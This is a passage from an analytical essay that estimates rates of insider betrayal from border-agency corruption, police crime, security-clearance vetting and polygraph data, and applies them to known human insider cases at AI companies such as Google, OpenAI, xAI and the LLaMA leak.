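Drug-trafficking organisations offer bribes to CBP's staff and also try to get their own people hired. Applicants for officer and agent posts go through a background investigation that covers ten years of their lives, including any criminal record and their finances. GAO's *Border Security* (2012) counts 144 current or former employees whom the authorities arrested or indicted for corruption between fiscal 2005, which began in October 2004, and fiscal 2012. By October 2012, courts had convicted 125 of them. The workforce grew from 42,409 to 60,591 over the period, and the yearly headcounts add up to 423,838 person-years:

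**144 people ÷ 423,838 person-years = 340 per million person-years**

CBP defines corruption as misusing the knowledge, access or authority of the job for personal gain. In 103 of the 144 cases, the employee also broke the laws that CBP enforces or helped someone else break them. CBP calls this "mission-compromising" corruption, and it occurred at a rate of 243 per million. The other 41 cases involved lesser abuses, such as stealing government property or looking up acquaintances in a government database.

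The 95% Poisson interval for all 144 cases is about 290 to 400 per million, but it is too narrow because arrests cluster in some years, with 8 in 2007 and 29 in 2009. Widening it to match the observed variation gives about 230 to 450 per million.

The headcount includes office staff who never inspect a vehicle. Almost everyone arrested was a port-of-entry officer or a Border Patrol agent, according to records in *13 CBP Employees Arrested for Corruption this Administration*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO obtained the records under freedom of information law. Officers and agents worked 225,761 person-years from 2006 to 2011, when CBP had 105 corruption cases. If all 105 involved officers or agents, their rate was 465 per million person-years.

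Most of these employees were paid to do something rather than to disclose secrets. In one case in CBP's *Report on Internal Investigations and Employee Accountability* for fiscal 2022, investigators found that an officer had changed names or number plates in the agency's databases on 22 occasions to get someone or something past the checks. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to smuggle goods and was sentenced to two years in prison. Some cases are closer to espionage. CBP lists passing sensitive information to a drug-trafficking organisation among its examples of mission-compromising corruption, and the charges in POGO's records include sharing top-secret data. No published count separates these cases from the rest.

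Some of the people arrested may have been corrupt before they joined. Police arrested an officer at a bridge in El Paso in 2007 for a marijuana conspiracy that had started in June 2003, and CBP suspected that she had taken the job to smuggle. She received a 20-year sentence. CBP estimated that if she had let through 5,000 pounds a month for those four years, the drugs would have been worth $288 million at retail. A smuggler could therefore pay an officer many times her salary and still make a large profit.

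### Border corruption since 2012

Later records show a lower rate. POGO's *Newly Obtained Records* reports 210 arrests from October 2004 to March 2018. Subtracting GAO's 144 leaves 66 arrests in about five and a half years, or roughly 200 per million person-years if the workforce stayed near 60,000. The subtraction is approximate because GAO counted indictments as well as arrests.

CBP reports nine corruption arrests in fiscal 2021 and three in fiscal 2022, when it employed 63,843 people. Using that headcount for both years gives 94 arrests per million employees a year, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 160. Part of the fall may come from CBP's new separate category for white-collar crime, which could include frauds that GAO counted as corruption. Adding all nine white-collar arrests from the two years raises the rate to 164 per million, still less than half the earlier figure.

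Late reports are unlikely to make much difference. CBP's total for all arrests in fiscal 2021 rose only from 253 to 256 in the following year's report. Fewer arrests could reflect less corruption, weaker enforcement, or both. In fiscal 2022 Congress funded 350 more posts for CBP's internal investigations, roughly doubling their resources, which suggests that investigators had been short of staff. James Tomsheck, a former head of internal affairs at CBP, told POGO that the scope of corruption remained unknown because officers hesitate to report each other. All the border rates count only known cases, and nobody has an estimate of the share of cases that are detected.

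*Corruption at Frontline Border Agency Still a Problem*, by the conservative campaign group Judicial Watch, describes six corruption cases from the first five months of 2025. One was a sentencing and one was a conviction, which leaves four new arrests or indictments, a rate of about 150 per million person-years. Four cases are too few to show whether the rate has risen since 2022.

The same article quotes an internal CBP study that found 0.25% of the workforce to be corrupt, based on 173 convictions and guilty pleas. That implies a workforce of about 69,000, not much more than the agency employs at one time. The study covered several years, so the percentage seems to be several years of convictions divided by a single year's staff, which is not an annual rate.

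### Police officers who commit crimes for profit

No government body counts arrests of American police officers. *Police Integrity Lost* (Stinson, Liederbach and colleagues, 2016) used automated news searches with 48 search terms to find cases, then coded each one from articles and court records. It identified 5,545 state and local officers arrested between 2005 and 2011. The most common charges were assault and drunk driving, and 1,396 of the officers had committed a crime for profit.

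The study gives the overall rate as 0.72 officers arrested per 1,000, which appears to be a slip. It takes its headcounts from a 2008 federal census, which found about 765,000 full-time officers. Dividing 5,545 by that number gives 0.72 per hundred over seven years, or about 1,040 per million person-years. For profit-motivated crime, the calculation is:

**1,396 officers ÷ (7 years × 765,000 officers) = 260 per million person-years**

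This rate looks similar to the border agency's, but the crimes are different. Most of the profit-motivated cases were theft or fraud, and 31% of the cases took place off duty. An officer who shoplifts off duty, for example, has not misused any access. Bribery was the most serious charge in only 56 cases, or about 10 per million person-years. This probably understates the rate of corrupt dealings with outsiders, because Stinson and colleagues classify each case by its most serious charge, and a bribed officer may also face a more serious charge than bribery.

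The search also missed arrests that no newspaper reported and crimes that never led to an arrest. Officers are reluctant to arrest one another, especially for drunk driving. In 68% of the profit-motivated cases, an agency other than the officer's employer made the arrest. Without outside agencies, many of these officers might have stayed in their jobs, and the known rate would have been lower.

Arrest rates for all crimes differ widely between police forces. New Orleans had 44 officers arrested per 1,000 over the seven years, while the New York State Police had about one. Stinson and colleagues warn against comparing agencies, because one department may investigate its own officers while another protects them. Even so, a difference of more than fortyfold makes a national average a poor guide to the rate in any one force.

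### Why removals are a poor measure of betrayal

Employers remove people far more often than they catch them betraying their trust. In fiscal 2022, CBP removed 88 employees and dismissed another 101 during probation, a combined rate of about 3,000 per million person-years. The rate of corruption arrests that year was 47 per million. Of the year's 221 arrests, 44% involved alcohol or drugs, 19% involved violence or disturbances at home, and 1% involved corruption.

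Removal rates include many people who did not betray their employer, and they also leave out most of the people who did. According to POGO's records, 124 of the CBP employees arrested for corruption resigned, while the agency removed or dismissed 52.

The number of disciplinary cases is even less informative. CBP took 1,751 formal disciplinary actions in fiscal 2022, mostly reprimands and short suspensions. The Washington Times (2018) reported 1,770 for fiscal 2017, so discipline hardly changed while corruption arrests appear to have fallen. Reports of serious but non-criminal misconduct rose from 2,174 to 5,059 in one year, which CBP attributes to staff sending emails from government accounts to outside ones. Investigators checked each case for sensitive information, but an email to a private account is usually more like Verizon's "convenience" cases than the sale of a secret.

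The same problem affects the Personnel Reliability Program, through which the US military decides who may work with nuclear weapons. Commanders can remove people from this duty for illness, heavy drinking, debt or taking medication that might impair their judgement. The program is meant to act before anything goes wrong, so a removal need not involve wrongdoing. Its removal rate measures unreliability, which is far more common than betrayal. A force that removes people more readily may be safer, and its higher removal rate need not mean that its members are less loyal.

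Bank regulators' bans come closer to measuring betrayal, because they usually follow deliberate misconduct. Federal regulators publish orders banning named people from banking, and a typical case is an employee who took money from customers' accounts. But the law also bars most people convicted of a crime of dishonesty, whether or not a regulator issues an order. The number of orders per bank employee would therefore miss some of the worst offenders. It would also mainly measure the theft of money, which an employee can spend without finding a buyer.

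### What the rates have in common

The table leaves out bank bans and removals from nuclear-weapons duty for these reasons. It includes CBP's dismissals for comparison.

| Workforce and act | Period | Cases | Person-years | Rate per million | Similarity to selling a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border staff, mission-compromising corruption | Fiscal 2005–2012 | 103 | 424,000 | 243 | High: most sold their access to outsiders |
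| Border staff, all corruption | Fiscal 2005–2012 | 144 | 424,000 | 340 | Mixed: includes theft and misuse of databases |
| Border staff, all corruption | October 2012–March 2018 | about 66 | about 327,000 | about 200 | Mixed |
| Border staff, all corruption | Fiscal 2021–2022 | 12 | about 128,000 | 94 | Mixed |
| Police, bribery as the gravest charge | 2005–2011 | 56 | 5.4 million | 10 | High: an outsider paid |
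| Police, crime for profit | 2005–2011 | 1,396 | 5.4 million | 260 | Low: mostly theft and fraud |
| Police, any crime | 2005–2011 | 5,545 | 5.4 million | 1,040 | Very low: mostly assault and drunk driving |
| Border staff, dismissals | Fiscal 2022 | 189 | 64,000 | 3,000 | Very low: mostly unsuitability |

An organisation with 1,000 staff would have a known case about every four years at the rate for mission-compromising corruption, and about every eleven years at the fiscal 2021–2022 rate for all corruption. At the rate since 1990, 1,000 people with Top Secret clearances would produce one known spy in about a thousand years. Background investigations alone clearly don't make betrayal as rare as known espionage is.

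Differences in opportunity probably explain much of this gap. A border officer can sell a single decision, get paid within days and do it again the next week. The smuggler finds out almost immediately whether the officer kept the bargain, so neither has to trust the other for long. A would-be spy has to find a foreign buyer without alerting the FBI, and the buyer has to decide whether the offer is a trap. Border corruption may also be easier to detect, since a seized shipment can lead investigators to the officer who let it through.

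Comparing border staff with police helps to separate the effect of opportunity from that of outside demand. Police officers handle cash, drugs and stolen property every day, and they commit crimes for profit about as often as border staff, even though few of them have a smuggling organisation trying to buy their help. Frequent opportunities therefore seem to be enough to produce a few hundred known cases per million a year. Police do seem to sell help to outsiders less often than border staff. Even if every police case with a drug offence as its gravest charge involved a paying outsider, those 189 cases and the 56 bribery cases would together amount to only about 46 per million, a fifth of the border rate for mission-compromising corruption. The police cases come from news searches, which miss more cases than CBP's own records do, so the true difference may be smaller.

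Comparisons within CBP support the same conclusion, but less strongly. About 55% of officers and agents worked on the southwest border between 2006 and 2011, and 65% of the employees who were arrested for corruption between 2005 and 2012 were stationed there. The arrest rate per employee was about 1.5 times as high there as elsewhere. If cartel money were the main cause, the difference would probably be larger, although smugglers also use airports and seaports in other regions. According to Judicial Watch, CBP's internal study found that employees who joined to commit crimes or were recruited by cartels helped smugglers only on the southwest border. Outside buyers seem to lead some employees to commit a particular kind of betrayal, in addition to the theft and fraud that occur wherever employees have the chance.

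## What vetting and monitoring do to the rate

The cleared spies in PERSEREC's database had all passed some form of vetting, and they knew the government was looking for spies. An employer that neither vets nor monitors its staff should expect more betrayal, but it is hard to say how much more. Turning away risky applicants probably explains only a small part of the difference. If an agency rejects one applicant in twenty, this halves the rate of spying only if the rejected applicants are about 21 times as likely to spy as the ones it admits. Monitoring and the fear of prison may matter more, but nobody has measured their effect.

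### How the government vets people

An applicant for a clearance fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether the applicant is eligible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). In the spring of 2026, DCSA's investigations for the most sensitive posts took 82 days on average, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting.

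About 80% of people start work before the adjudicator decides, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which uses data from roughly half of all agencies. That figure includes many people whose jobs involve no secrets.

Investigators used to reinvestigate clearance holders at fixed intervals. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports that by 2017, backlogs had stretched the intervals to six years for Top Secret holders and ten for Secret holders. Continuous vetting has replaced these periodic reinvestigations. Computers regularly search government and public records and alert an official to review any new entry, such as an arrest. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

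### What refusal can achieve

ODNI's *2012 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2013) gives refusal rates for seven agencies. The CIA refused 4.9% of cases, the NSA 5.7% and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs spy satellites, 5.9%. The State Department refused 0.6% and the FBI 0.1%. The rates also vary by year. The NSA refused 8.0% in 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists. C4ISRNET's *NSA, NGA lead in clearance rejection* (2015) describes a report in which the NSA's rate was 9.2%.

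The CIA's refusal rate is about fifty times the FBI's, probably because agencies drop doubtful applicants at different stages and only some of those decisions count as refusing a clearance. The two agencies' applicants are unlikely to differ that much in trustworthiness. ODNI also calculates its percentages from all the cases an agency decided, which may include renewals. If half of the CIA's cases were renewals, it refused about 10% of its new applicants.

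Suppose that an agency refuses 5% of applicants, and that they are k times as likely to spy as the people it admits. Without vetting, the workforce would consist of 95 ordinary people for every five risky ones, so:

**unvetted rate ÷ vetted rate = 0.95 + 0.05k**

If 5% of applicants are refused and they are three times as risky as those who are cleared, the unvetted rate is only 1.1 times the vetted rate. The refused applicants would have to be 21 times as risky for the unvetted rate to be double the vetted rate. The table shows the ratio for other refusal rates.

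| How risky refused applicants are (k) | 1% refused | 5% refused | 10% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 10 times | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| 21 times | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 times | 1.99 | 5.95 | 10.90 |

A k of 21 means that the refused 5% would have committed more than half of all the espionage in an unvetted workforce. This is a demanding requirement, because adjudicators would have to identify these people at the start of their careers, often many years before any of them tried to spy.

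The formula leaves out people who never apply because they expect to fail. It also treats every refusal as a judgement about risk, although some of those refused are honest people with complicated lives. ODNI notes that applicants with rare language skills often have foreign ties that take longer to investigate.

### Whether future spies look different when they apply

Many known spies had problems that the clearance rules treat as warning signs. Of the 117 spies Wood and Wiskoff studied, 39 had drunk heavily or used illegal drugs, and at least ten had gambled frequently. Debt was part of the motive for 21. Forty-one had foreign relatives, which the rules treat as a possible means of pressure. Wood and Wiskoff concluded that screening was needed, especially for young military recruits, and recommended better financial checks for people seeking lower-level clearances.

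These counts alone can't give k, because Wood and Wiskoff did not compare the spies with colleagues who stayed loyal. A third of the spies had misused alcohol or drugs. If we assume that 10% of their colleagues had too, people with this history were about 4.5 times as likely to become known spies as people without it. If we assume 20%, they were twice as likely. Rejecting everyone with this history would then have reduced espionage per person by about a quarter in the first case and a sixth in the second.

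Two opposing biases affect this estimate. Adjudicators had presumably refused the worst cases, so the applicants they turned away may have been riskier than the heavy drinkers they let in. But heavy drinkers and drug users seem easier to catch. They made up 49% of the spies whom investigators stopped at the first attempt, compared with 27% of those who passed something on. If undiscovered spies resemble the successful ones, the known cases exaggerate the link between substance abuse and spying.

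Interviews with convicted spies suggest that most changed after they were hired. Fischer's *Espionage* describes Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists questioned about thirty convicted spies, most of them in prison. None had taken a trusted job intending to spy. Typically, someone with an existing psychological weakness ran into a crisis, such as debt or a bereavement, and turned to espionage as a way out. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer. The researchers also found that the spies typically did not abuse drugs or alcohol while they held their trusted posts, though they sometimes did before or after.

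Prisoners have a reason to say that they started out loyal, and only those willing to talk took part. Even if all thirty told the truth and were a random sample, by the rule of three, up to 10% of spies could still have joined intending to spy. Gabriele Gast, for example, was already working for the Stasi when West German intelligence hired her, and Glenn Shriver applied to the CIA on China's behalf.

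The interviews and PERSEREC's counts are compatible. A person can bring a drinking problem into a job and turn to espionage only ten years later, when his marriage fails. But most people with such problems never betray anyone, even in a crisis, which keeps k low. A k between 3 and 10 seems reasonable for refused applicants. At a 5% refusal rate, this makes the unvetted rate 1.1 to 1.5 times the vetted one. The range for k is a judgement, since no agency has published what became of the people it turned away.

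Wood and Wiskoff thought the greater danger came from people who had held trusted positions for years. Spies who passed information were older and better educated than those who tried and failed. None of the 11 spies who were senior sergeants, their Navy equivalents or warrant officers was stopped at the first attempt. Yet the government put most of its security effort into new applicants. Wood and Wiskoff suggested reconsidering that balance, and continuous vetting is an attempt to change it.

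### What continuous vetting finds

By the summer of 2026, continuous vetting covered 78% of the vetted federal workforce, including everyone in national security posts. DCSA estimates that it now discovers problems three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. Earlier discovery could matter a great deal if people turn to espionage during a crisis. An employer that learns of a debt within weeks can help the person or restrict his access before he looks for a buyer for secrets.

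The Performance Accountability Council reported that in late 2025 the system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled. An alert is actionable if it contains information that is new to officials and that they need to review. That rate is about 45,000 alerts a year per million people. At the known espionage rate of 0.4 per million, there are more than 100,000 alerts for each publicly known spy. If only a fifth of spies ever become known, there are about 23,000 alerts for each spy.

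An alert is therefore almost no evidence of espionage, though it may be good evidence of a problem that deserves attention. Continuous vetting also relies on problems that leave a record, so it might never have flagged Victor Manuel Rocha, who spied for Cuba out of conviction.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of how staff behave. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) reports that it rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones estimates from an official chart that it peaked near 125,000 that summer and fell to about 50,000 the next quarter. Federal employees' behavior can't have improved that much in three months, so the checks or the counting must have changed. The Department of Homeland Security alone handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and rated 2% of them high risk, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous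 Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The department must be counting many alerts that the council leaves out.

The published figures don't show how many alerts led to someone losing a clearance or whether any exposed a spy. Contractors have asked DCSA how it resolves alerts, and the agency is still collecting that data. The backlog of alerts that need further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delayed upgrades limit what continuous vetting can do.

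All these figures come from a system with serious record-keeping problems. In a report published in December 2025, GAO checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had to give ODNI for one quarter of 2024. It found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete, or 63% in all. About half of the inaccurate figures were off by 50% or more. The errors affected figures on continuous vetting, investigations and adjudications. Of the figures on how long vetting takes, which ODNI watches most closely, 86% were wrong, mostly because DCSA had left out too many slow cases.

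GAO chose the seven agencies deliberately, so the 63% may not apply to the whole government, but those agencies are responsible for reporting on more than 90% of people with clearances. GAO could compare the statistics only with the agencies' own case files, which may also contain errors. The audit did not cover the 2012 refusal rates, but differences of a percentage point or two between agencies or years are still too small to interpret with confidence.

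### Why rare events defeat screening

Alerts greatly outnumber spies because spies are so rare, and any other screening method has the same difficulty. The polygraph is the best-studied example. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses these responses to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Academies, uses the example of an imaginary agency with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies.

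The example assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail. If they raise the threshold so that only 39 innocent employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass. At the higher threshold the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone innocent without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

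Ten spies among 10,000 employees is 1,000 per million, far more than any plausible estimate for cleared Americans. A more realistic calculation needs prevalence rather than incidence, because a test for past espionage can't identify someone who will start next year. At the known rate since 1990 of 0.4 per million a year, and with an average of five years per spy, about 2 people per million are spying at any time. If only one spy in five becomes known, the number is 10 per million, close to the 9 per million known to be active in 1985. The table shows the expected results of testing a million people.

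| Active spies per million | Threshold | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the Council's example) | Low | 800 | 160,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 (the Council's example) | High | 200 | 3,900 | 20 |
| 10 (one spy in five becomes known) | Low | 8 | 160,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 (one spy in five becomes known) | High | 2 | 3,900 | 2,000 |
| 2 (known rate only) | Low | 1.6 | 160,000 | 100,000 |
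| 2 (known rate only) | High | 0.4 | 3,900 | 10,000 |

As spies become rarer, the number caught falls in proportion, but about the same number of innocent people fail. An agency with 10,000 staff would have about a 2% chance of employing at least one active spy at the known rate, or 10% at the corrected rate. With the low threshold, it would flag about 1,600 people at either rate.

A second check on everyone who failed would help, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose follow-up investigations cleared 99% of the innocent people and missed no spies. With 10 active spies per million and the low threshold, investigators would still have 1,600 innocent suspects and eight spies. Doctors can use imperfect tests for rare diseases when they have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. The National Research Council found that no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph.

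Polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the example assumes. The 57 studies in the review all tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, so the examiner knew exactly what to ask. Someone screening employees has to ask vaguer questions, and a trained spy may know how to control their responses. The same test is far more useful in a criminal investigation. With an accuracy index of 0.80, 81% of those who fail are guilty if half the suspects are guilty, but only about 0.4% of those who fail are spies if one employee in 1,000 is a spy.

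Agencies can avoid accusing thousands of loyal people by making the polygraph easy to pass. Of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs that the Defense Department reported in 2001, only 3% produced a significant response or useful information. The National Research Council inferred that most serious spies would pass such a test. It judged that Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, could have taken three polygraphs in fifteen years and still done great damage before being caught. Stricter testing has drawbacks too. At one point the CIA had several hundred employees with unresolved results, and some of their careers stalled for years.

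### Whether screening deters

Screening may reduce spying by deterring people, even if it catches few spies. Someone who expects a polygraph may not apply for the job, may confess to a lesser breach, or may decide that selling secrets is too dangerous. Even an inaccurate test could have these effects if people believed it worked. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs probably deter some people and prompt some admissions, but it found too little research on deterrence to estimate the size of the effect.

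Project Slammer offers some indirect support. According to Fischer, many of the spies said they went ahead partly because they thought their co-workers were very unlikely to notice and report them. This suggests that a more watchful workplace might have stopped them. However, the interviews covered only people who had not been deterred, and who were explaining their decisions after being caught. Finding out how many others had considered espionage and decided against it would require asking people who never spied.

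The historical record is mixed. Espionage reached its highest known rate in the 1980s, just after the government had begun to prosecute spies more aggressively. The fall after 1990 could be a delayed result of the arrests, but would-be spies could also no longer sell secrets to the Soviet Union. Before comprehensive vetting began in 1947, hundreds of Americans worked for Soviet intelligence. Vetting may have helped end that, but so did the decline of American communism and the exposure of the Soviet networks.

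Border staff are also vetted and investigated, yet from 2005 to 2012 their known rate of mission-compromising corruption was about 600 times the known rate of espionage. Deterrence therefore seems weak when buyers are close at hand. It may work better against espionage, where the penalties are heavier and a stranger offering money could be an FBI agent.

Monitoring also affects how many cases become known, which makes its deterrent effect hard to measure. If an agency improves its monitoring, fewer people may spy, but it will catch a larger share of those who do, so the known rate could rise while the true rate falls. An employer with no monitoring could have a high true rate and no known cases.

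The rate without vetting or monitoring therefore depends mostly on how many more people would be willing to spy if there were no risk of detection, which nobody has measured. For Top Secret holders since 1990, the estimated true rate is 4.5 per million a year if one spy in five becomes known. Ending clearance refusals might multiply that by 1.1 to 1.5. If removing the risk of detection also doubled the number of people willing to spy, the rate would be about 10 to 14 per million a year, and if it increased that number tenfold, about 50 to 70.

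## Known insider cases at AI companies

No employee is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models, whose developer keeps the weights private). One Google engineer lost a court case over stolen documents, and people whom Meta and Mistral trusted with weights have leaked them. This record is too short and covers too few people to show that AI staff are unusually loyal. If 1,000 people had access for four years without a theft, the true rate could still be as high as 750 per million person-years, higher than almost every rate of betrayal found in other workforces.

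### Linwei Ding and Google's AI chips

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the networking cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They explained how Google trains and runs its models, but the charges did not concern model weights.

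While still employed, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then set up his own company in China and acted as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to make an AI supercomputer for them. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Ding pasted documents into a note-taking app and saved them as PDFs, and he asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google locked him out of its network in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads, after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in China. Ding had to promote the start-up because he was raising money, but someone secretly supplying a foreign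 intelligence service would have had no reason to present in public.

On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Only economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

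On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

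Ding's sentence was light, given that the maximum was ten years for each theft count. Long prison terms may be part of why so few cleared people become spies, and an engineer who reads about Ding's case has less to fear than a cleared person would.

In most respects Ding resembles the typical thief in the CERT collection, an engineer who takes technical material to start a competing business. But most of those thefts happened within a month of the thief's resignation, while Ding had finished uploading about eight months before he left. A company that reviewed only the final month of departing employees' activity would have missed the uploads.

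One can calculate a rate from this case, though not a very useful one. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he took. Over four years that is 640,000 person-years, so one thief gives a rate of 1.6 per million person-years, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 8.7. If only 5,000 engineers could open the most valuable documents, the rate would be 50 per million. The lawyers had a reason to stress wide access, since information must be reasonably well protected to count legally as a trade secret. More seriously, the calculation uses Google because it had a known case, and leaves out comparable companies without one.

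Ding may not be the only insider to have stolen trade secrets from Google. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces the indictment of three engineers for allegedly conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other firms and moving confidential data to locations including Iran. An indictment is an accusation, so the three don't yet belong in a count of known cases.

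### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

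Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' allegations. They say the recorder had been in place for about two days, and that Alfozan had used a productivity tool to ask where executives and outside partners met. Cameras had filmed him near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag that also held his wallet. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the hardware was a circuit board that sells for $13.99.

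Alfozan had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. The company was assessing its own security while the FBI was still investigating, but no prosecutor has contradicted its statement.

It is unclear whether he was working for anyone. Prosecutors said in October that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that on 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi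 Arabia. Prosecutors reply that their investigation isn't finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

This case shouldn't count as a betrayal before the trial. If a jury convicts him, he will fit the definition of a malicious insider, because his job got him into the building. He still wouldn't count towards a rate of theft of model weights. A rate calculated only for people with access to weights might exclude him entirely, although a recording of OpenAI's executives could be very valuable to a rival or a government.

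OpenAI also fired three safety researchers around that time, citing a "breach of trust". The researchers deny wrongdoing. Employers can count more cases of betrayal than courts do, and they can be wrong about them.

### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers, and had access to components across all of the company's technology, according to PPC Land. xAI alleges that he uploaded confidential files to personal storage on 25 July 2025, three days before he resigned. He intended to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) adds that he had just sold about $7 million of xAI shares and that, according to the company, he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

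These are only xAI's claims in a civil case, and they concern trade secrets and confidential files rather than the weights of its model, Grok. If they are true, Li's case is closer than Ding's to the usual pattern, in which an employee steals in the last days of a job and then goes to a competitor. It would also show that rich employees sometimes steal.

xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, which it accused of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint and lost again in June. Lin wrote that employers would otherwise risk liability whenever they asked a candidate about past work,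 as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports. Neither ruling decided whether Li took anything.

Li's case also shows that picking the denominator after the event can produce an absurd rate. Twenty engineers over a year and a half make 30 person-years, so one theft would give a rate of about 33,000 per million person-years.

Other recent prosecutions in the AI industry involve hardware. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions an Nvidia employee whom Taiwanese prosecutors detained in a chip-smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro who faces charges over exports to China. Counting these cases would inflate a betrayal rate, because selling servers to a forbidden customer is a different act from stealing a secret.

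### Why documents are easier to take than weights

Ding's 2,000 pages, at perhaps 100 kilobytes each, would fill 200 megabytes. A two-terabyte model is 10,000 times as large. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, the documents would take less than three minutes to upload and the model about 18 days. A company that limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store its weights therefore has much longer to notice a theft of the weights than a theft of documents.

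The limit does not stop someone who can plug in a portable drive, since a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. But that person would need access to a machine that holds the weights and accepts the drive. Many more people can open an internal design document, and they do so every day for work, so one more download attracts little attention.

Code falls between documents and weights. It is usually small enough to copy quickly, and engineers need it on their computers, but a rival who has only the training code still has to pay for the training. For these reasons, an AI company should expect more thefts of documents and code than of weights. A finding that staff sometimes take documents is weak evidence about how many would take weights.

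### The leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model

The best-known leaks of restricted weights came from outside the companies that trained the models. In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

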